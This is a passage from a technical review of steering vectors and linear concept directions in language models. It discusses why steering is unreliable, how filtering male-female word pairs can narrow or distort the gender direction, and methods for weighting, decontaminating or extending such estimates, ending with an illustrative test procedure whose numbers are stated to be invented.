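Braun studied these differences in a chat version of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. His 36 datasets contain questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a particular behavior. For example, a question that tests for impatience offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For each behavior, he averaged the difference between the model's internal states after the two answers over 250 questions. He then added this average difference to the model's internal states while it answered 500 other questions.

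He measured both the average change in the model's preference and the share of questions where steering made the intended answer less likely. The average can be positive even when steering fails on many questions. For example, if the changes in the log odds of the intended answer are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2, steering still makes that answer less likely on about 20 per cent of the questions.

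Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences agreed more closely, and also when the states after the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering direction. He concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

Poor separation, like low agreement, could come from badly chosen examples or from a behavior that has no single direction. Braun tested seven ways of phrasing the prompts, and the resulting vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors, which suggests the second explanation. However, all seven used the same datasets, so a problem with the questions themselves would have affected every vector.

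Tan and colleagues (2024), whose study Braun describes and builds on, found that most of the behaviors that were hard to steer in LLaMA-2 were also hard to steer in Qwen-14B, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain the difficulty. The difficulty could still come from either the behaviors themselves or the questions that represent them.

### Failures that have nothing to do with the examples

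Part of the unreliability comes from the question format, because the two answers differ in their letter, A or B, as well as in the behavior. If the intended answer is B in 60 per cent of the questions, the average difference contains 0.2 of the step from A to B (0.6 minus 0.4). Making each letter the intended answer equally often removes this contamination. Tan and colleagues found that even with balanced letters, the model's bias toward certain answers, such as A over B or "Yes" over "No", explained some of the failures.

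The vectors also had consistently less effect when Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. They carried over best when the model already showed the behavior without steering. The royal prompts may have similarly helped Park and colleagues, since the model was already about to write a royal title.

Steering strength and layer also matter. Braun notes that very strong steering makes the text less fluent, and that a vector loses much of its effect in a layer far from the one it came from. Word pairs in unembedding space have a similar problem. As Lee and colleagues point out, the theory behind them applies only to the last layer, while studies of sentiment, political views and other features usually find the strongest effects in the middle layers. A word-pair direction that fails in a middle layer may therefore be a good direction used in the wrong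 layer.

A researcher could separate these explanations by changing only the word pairs. They could estimate male⇒female from family words, from job titles and from the full list, then apply each direction at the same layer and strength to the same sentences about nurses, teachers and engineers. If all three directions fail on the same sentences, the more likely cause is the layer, the strength or the idea of a single direction. If the direction from family words fails mainly on sentences about work and the one from job titles doesn't, the choice of pairs matters.

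## How can pairs be cleaned without narrowing the concept?

Besides dropping a doubtful pair, a researcher can limit the harm it does by changing how much each pair counts, finding another vector for a split word, subtracting a contaminant, or estimating more than one direction.

### Weighting the pairs that survive

Suppose a gender list starts with 20 pairs of family words and 30 pairs of job titles, and the single-token filter keeps 10 of the family pairs and 3 of the job pairs. As in the earlier example, the words in a family pair differ by u + 0.8k and those in a job pair by u + 0.8e. The filter cuts job titles from 60 per cent of the list to 23 per cent, which moves the mean difference from u + 0.32k + 0.48e to u + 0.62k + 0.18e.

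Inverse-probability weighting reverses this by giving more weight to the kinds of pairs that rarely survive. Let sᵢ be 1 if pair i survives and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the survival rate for pairs of its kind. The weighted mean is

m = Σ (sᵢ dᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (sᵢ / pᵢ)

Half of the family words passed the filter, so each remaining one gets a weight of 2. One in ten job titles passed, so each remaining one gets a weight of 10. The 10 family words now count as 20 and the 3 job titles as 30, and the mean is u + 0.32k + 0.48e again.

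Stratifying gives the same result. The researcher averages each group separately, then combines the two averages in the proportions 40 to 60, or in others that suit the target population. The groups can also be frequency bands or languages.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier because a few pairs dominate it. The usual measure is the effective number of pairs, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a pair's weight. Here it is 50² / 340, or about 7, so the estimate from the 13 weighted pairs is only as precise as one from about 7 unweighted pairs. If each pair's noise is about 3.2 times as long as u, as assumed earlier, weighting would add more error than it removes. It would help only if the noise were less than about 1.7 times as long as u.

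Weighting the surviving pairs by the inverse of their survival rate also assumes that the three surviving job titles are typical of the 27 that the filter dropped. They probably aren't, because the survivors are common words like "actor" and "actress". Dividing the job titles into frequency bands may not fix this, because the rarest band may have no survivors. Its survival rate would then be zero and its weight, 1/0, would be undefined. No other weight would work either, because a dropped pair has sᵢ = 0 and adds nothing to the sum whatever its weight. Counting "actress" ten times, for example, doesn't supply the unembedding vector that LLaMA-2 lacks for "princess".

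### A word as a list of vectors

Valois and colleagues keep words that are split into several tokens by giving each word one vector per token, because few words in a multilingual dictionary are single tokens. In LLaMA-2, "princess" would become the ordered list γ(prin), γ(cess). Mathematicians call such a list a frame if none of its vectors is a linear combination of the others. The Frame Representation Hypothesis is that language models encode words as frames.

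Token order matters because the same tokens can form different words. Google's Gemma 2 builds "admit" from "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" (half) from "mit" and "ad". Averaging the token vectors would give both words the same vector.

To compare two words, Valois and colleagues match their tokens by position. If the words have k₁ and k₂ tokens, with vectors aⱼ and bⱼ scaled to length one, their correlation is

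ρ = Σ aⱼᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ bⱼ / √(k₁k₂)

where the sum covers only the positions that both words have. A concept is an average of frames. They combine the first tokens of all the words that share the concept, then the second tokens, and so on, and take the nearest set of perpendicular vectors. Gender is the difference between the frame for female words and the frame for male words. This doesn't require pairs, so "baroness" could contribute even without "baron".

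Frames keep words that split into several tokens, but matching by position can lose what distinguishes them. "Prince" is one token and "princess" is two, "prin" and "cess", so their correlation depends on "prin" and ignores "cess". The female average also includes "prin" in the first position, along with "queen" and "woman", which brings back the fragment that the single-token filter removed. If "emperor" and "empress" share a first token, they differ only in later positions, while "king" and "queen" differ in the first.

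Valois and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 model families. More than 99 per cent of words had linearly independent token vectors, as the definition of a frame requires. This is weak evidence, since a few random vectors in thousands of dimensions would almost certainly be independent too. They also found that words project positively onto the frames of their own concepts, while random frames project close to zero. But each word had helped define the frame it was compared with, so the words would have scored above zero even if they were unrelated to each other.

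They then used frames to guide what a model writes. At each step, they took the model's k most likely next tokens and chose the one that brought its internal states closest to the concept frame. With the frame for woman minus man, Llama 3.1 70B moved further towards "woman" as k increased. They measured success by the projection onto the same frame that the method was maximizing, so it would probably have risen even if the frame represented gender badly. They tested only this concept quantitatively, because of limited resources, and note that a large k can make the text incoherent.

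Reading a single vector from inside the model after a word's last token avoids the need to match tokens by position. Kaplan and colleagues found that the middle layers often combine the tokens of a split word into a representation of the whole word. But the vector depends on the layer and the surrounding text, and the simple formula for the relative probability of two words no longer applies.

Researchers can also build test sets that don't depend on single tokens. Gong and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,200 counterfactual pairs in which every concept takes two to four tokens in all five of their models. About 37 per cent of its test items involve a single written word, such as "blackmail", and the rest involve phrases. These pairs contrast many concepts, so a gender test would need its own list, but researchers could select its pairs in the same way.

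### Directions without word pairs

In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) replace word pairs with pairs of prompts. They point out that king and queen differ in more than gender. One starts with *k* and the other with *q*, and they are neighboring cards in a deck. Other concepts have no suitable pairs. Lee and colleagues give the example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no natural opposite.

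For each pair of prompts, Nguyen and Leng subtract one internal state from the other. They then scale each difference to length one before adding them up:

v ∝ Σ dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖

They derive this from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the normal distribution for directions. It gives a direction x a probability density proportional to exp(κ μ·x), where μ is the mean direction and κ measures how tightly the directions cluster around it. The log-likelihood of n observed directions is therefore a constant plus κ μ·(x₁ + … + xₙ), which is highest when μ points along their sum.

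Scaling every difference to the same length limits the influence of an unusually long one without dropping it. Suppose three pairs differ by (0, −1), (0, −1) and (−10, −1). The ordinary mean is about 73 degrees from the vertical, while the mean of the scaled differences is about 25 degrees from it. But scaling also makes a very short difference, which may be mostly noise, count as much as any other.

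The method assumes that the differences scatter evenly around one direction and that this direction is the concept. Two clusters, such as family words and job titles, would violate the first assumption. Contamination shared by all the prompts, or prompts that cover only part of the concept, would violate the second. More data from the same source wouldn't help with either problem.

In their experiments on truthfulness and utility, scaling gave a result very similar to the ordinary mean difference. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models distinguish facts from plausible falsehoods, scaling raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2 chat models by 1.3 to 2 percentage points over principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main direction of variation. That comparison doesn't show how much scaling improves on the mean difference.

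They also repeated the experiment that steered "king" towards "queen", using the original 15 prompts. Their direction worked as expected, while the PCA direction pushed the model the opposite way. A principal component has no inherent sign, so reversing the vector might have fixed part of that failure. To estimate their direction, they had the model read each word followed by a space and took its internal state at the space. This method would also have worked for "princess", but they used the existing word lists, which the single-token filter had already shortened.

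Another approach is to keep the words but drop the pairing. In 2016, Drozd and colleagues recommended averaging differences, but they also trained a classifier to recognize the second word of a relation. To find the capital of France, for example, they looked for a word that was both likely to be a capital and close to "France". With word2vec vectors, this raised accuracy on derivation in the Bigger Analogy Test Set from 15.2 per cent with the average difference to 45.6 per cent. The vectors therefore contained information that the average did not capture. But recognizing a class of words is a different task from finding a direction that turns "king" into "queen".

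Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent a concept such as "is an animal" by its own vector, without defining an opposite. They estimated vectors for more than 900 such concepts from WordNet. This removes the need to pair words, but each word still needs a usable vector, and someone still has to choose the words.

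### Subtracting a contaminant

If the main worry is word frequency, a researcher can keep every pair and subtract the frequency direction. For an estimated concept direction m and a frequency direction f, the corrected direction is

m′ = m − (⟨m, f⟩ / ⟨f, f⟩) f

Suppose the estimated gender direction is m = u + 0.5f, where u is the true gender direction, f is the true frequency direction, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. Removing the component of m along f leaves u. But the frequency direction must also be estimated from word pairs, and those pairs can be flawed. If the rarer words in them lean female, the estimate might be f + 0.5u. Removing the component of m along this estimate leaves 0.6u − 0.3f, which is at the same angle from u as m was, but on the other side. If the coefficient on u in the frequency estimate were larger than 0.5, the correction would make the gender direction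 less accurate.

The corrected direction is perpendicular to the estimated frequency direction by construction, so their right angle is no evidence of success.

An alternative is to estimate the effect of frequency from the gender pairs themselves. Let gᵢ be the logarithm of how many times more common the male word is than the female word, and fit

dᵢ = a + b gᵢ + noise

The vector a is the expected difference between two equally common words, so it serves as the corrected direction. Suppose one pair has a gap of 1 and differs by (1, 0.2), and another has a gap of 3 and differs by (1, 0.6). Then b is (0, 0.2) and a is (1, 0), while the ordinary mean is (1, 0.4).

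This can also remove part of the concept. If the family words all have a gap of 0 and the job titles all have a gap of 2, the fit attributes the whole difference between the two groups to frequency. The corrected direction is then u + 0.8k, the same as if the researcher had dropped every job title. Avoiding this requires pairs with different gaps within each group. Pairs such as widower and widow, where the female word is more common, are especially useful.

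Drozd and colleagues tried something similar when they reduced the weight of the dimensions that distinguish the two classes of words in a relation, such as singular and plural nouns. Accuracy on inflection rose from 65.2 to 72.2 per cent with one set of vectors but hardly changed with word2vec, where accuracy on derivation fell from 45.6 to 44.2 per cent.

A researcher can also reduce side effects when applying the direction. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, propose a method called dual steering. It moves the context vector λ in small steps Δλ that satisfy

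Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = ε v

where ε sets the size of the step. This resembles the causal inner product, but it weights each token by its current probability instead of counting the whole vocabulary equally. They prove that, among all context vectors that change the concept by a given amount, this path leads to the one that least disturbs the model's predictions. The proof takes v as given, so it doesn't correct a contaminated or narrow direction. They acknowledge that the quality of the direction strongly affects the results.

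### Allowing several dimensions

When family words and job titles point in different directions, a small subspace may be able to include both. Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes estimating such a subspace from pairs of texts that differ in one concept. The method makes the difference vectors the columns of a matrix D, computes DDᵀ/n for the n pairs, and keeps the main eigenvectors, which are the perpendicular directions that account for most of the differences.

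For a list with equal numbers of family words and job titles, the main eigenvector points along the ordinary mean and accounts for about 80 per cent of the squared length of the differences. The second points along k − e and accounts for the other 20 per cent. Every pair's difference lies in the plane of these two directions, but its cosine with the mean alone is only about 0.90.

A subspace fits the pairs better than a single direction does, even when the extra dimension is contamination. If e represents word frequency, the method still finds k − e. More dimensions also fit more noise. With 11 pairs, 11 dimensions fit every pair perfectly, even if the pairs are unrelated. If a filter has already dropped the job titles, only u + 0.8k remains, so the subspace can't recover what the filter removed.

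Sood therefore suggests estimating the subspace separately from random halves of the data, and from different kinds of examples, to see whether the results agree. Researchers would also test whether positions in the subspace follow human ratings of the concept, and whether they follow unwanted properties such as text length or sentiment. If these checks fail, Sood recommends concluding that the data don't support a clean subspace, but gives no numerical cut-offs for failure.

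*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) weakens each dimension according to the strength of its signal instead of keeping a fixed number of dimensions. The resulting subspaces captured more than 95 per cent of the ordinary mean-difference direction, but this doesn't show that their other dimensions belong to the concept. The subspaces of different concepts also overlapped, with scores of 0.18 to 0.38.

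Tests of such a subspace need to measure how much of the concept steering covers, as well as whether steering produces the concept at all. A vector that always makes a model write "woman" would produce the concept without covering queens, nurses or aunts. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with many possible values, adds a diversity score that measures this coverage. A similar score for gender would be a fairly direct test of narrowing.

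### A procedure for male⇒female

The methods above can be combined into a procedure for checking how a filter has changed a gender direction. This procedure is not an established standard, and the numbers in it are invented.

The researcher first defines the target words, for example English nouns for people, with family words and job titles counting equally. They then collect candidate pairs without looking at the tokenizer and set some aside for testing. The held-out pairs should include some where the female word is more common. The researcher logs each remaining pair, along with any problem and how they handled it.

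| Pair | Problem | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| actor, actress | none found | keep |
| king, queen | "Queen" is also a band | keep and mark as ambiguous |
| man, woman | "man" is also a verb | keep and mark as ambiguous |
| prince, princess | "princess" has no unembedding vector | use only inside the model |
| priest, nun | the words name different roles | drop as an error |
| widower, widow | the female word is more common | hold out for testing |

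The log separates pairs that are wrong, like priest and nun, from pairs that are only hard to measure. It also lets others compute the survival rate for each kind of word.

Next, the researcher estimates the direction in four ways: from all usable pairs, from only the unambiguous pairs, from only the pairs that agree with one another, and with a correction for frequency. They should use vectors from one layer inside the model, with the same template for every word, because pairs that the single-token filter removes, like prince and princess, have difference vectors there. The researcher can then apply that filter and measure how far it moves the mean difference vector, which is impossible in unembedding space. The result applies to that layer, so it's only indirect evidence about unembedding vectors.

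Kept and dropped pairs will give somewhat different directions even if the filter is harmless, because short lists are noisy. To correct for this, the researcher can estimate the reliability of each list, the cosine expected between its direction and that of another list of the same kind and size. If two pairs on a list of n have an average cosine of c, then

reliability = nc / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With c = 0.09, the reliability is 0.52 for 11 kept pairs and 0.79 for 39 dropped ones. If the directions from the two lists have a cosine of 0.45, the corrected value is 0.45 / √(0.52 × 0.79), or about 0.70. A value near 1 would suggest that the two lists differ only by noise. The correction isn't valid for pairs the researcher selected for agreement, because that selection raises c.

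The last step is to test how each direction changes what the model writes. Park and colleagues measured how steering changed the odds of "queen" against "king", but Park, Nief and colleagues point out that such ratios can miss side effects. Suppose a model completes "He is my" with "father" 60 per cent of the time, "mother" 10 per cent and "friend" 30 per cent. Ideal steering towards female would swap the first two figures and leave "friend" at 30. A worse vector might give "father" 5 per cent, "mother" 30 and "friend" 65. Both make "mother" six times as likely as "father", but the worse vector also halves the pair's total probability, from 70 per cent to 35.

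For each direction, the researcher should record the total probability the model gives to the words in the test pairs, and the share of that total that goes to the female words. If a word is split into several tokens, the researcher should multiply the tokens' probabilities and keep steering until the model has written the last one. The test sentences should make the words plausible without revealing the person's gender, as "The castle belonged to the" does for baron and baroness.

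To compare directions fairly, the researcher adjusts the strength of each until female words get 80 per cent of the pair probability on ordinary held-out pairs, then uses that strength on the harder test pairs. Random lists of the same length as the filtered one show how much the results vary just from having fewer pairs. The table gives the female words' share in several possible outcomes.

| Direction | Pairs where the female word is more common | Dropped job titles with equally common words | Likely explanation |
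|---|---|---|---|
| All usable pairs | 60% | 74% | the baseline |
| Random short lists | 52–62% | 66–76% | variation from noise |
| Filtered, outcome A | 75% | 75% | the filter removed contamination |
| Filtered, outcome B | 59% | 51% | the filter narrowed the concept |
| Filtered, outcome C | 55% | 69% | no effect beyond noise |
| Filtered, outcome D | 74% | 53% | it did both |

In outcome A, the researcher can use the filtered direction. In outcome B, the dropped job titles belong in the estimate, perhaps with more weight or in a second dimension. In outcome C, there is no reason to filter, since the full list gives a more precise estimate. In outcome D, it is better to correct the frequency of the dropped pairs than to remove them.

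If none of the directions already estimated works on the dropped job titles, researchers can estimate a new one from half of those titles and test it on the other half, as in the test proposed for rare pairs. The result can show whether the dropped titles share a direction of their own.

The main weakness of this test is the small number of suitable pairs. English has few pairs like widower and widow, so a change from 60 to 75 per cent could come from one or two unusual words. The researcher should report the result for every pair, so that readers can see whether the average depends on a few of them.
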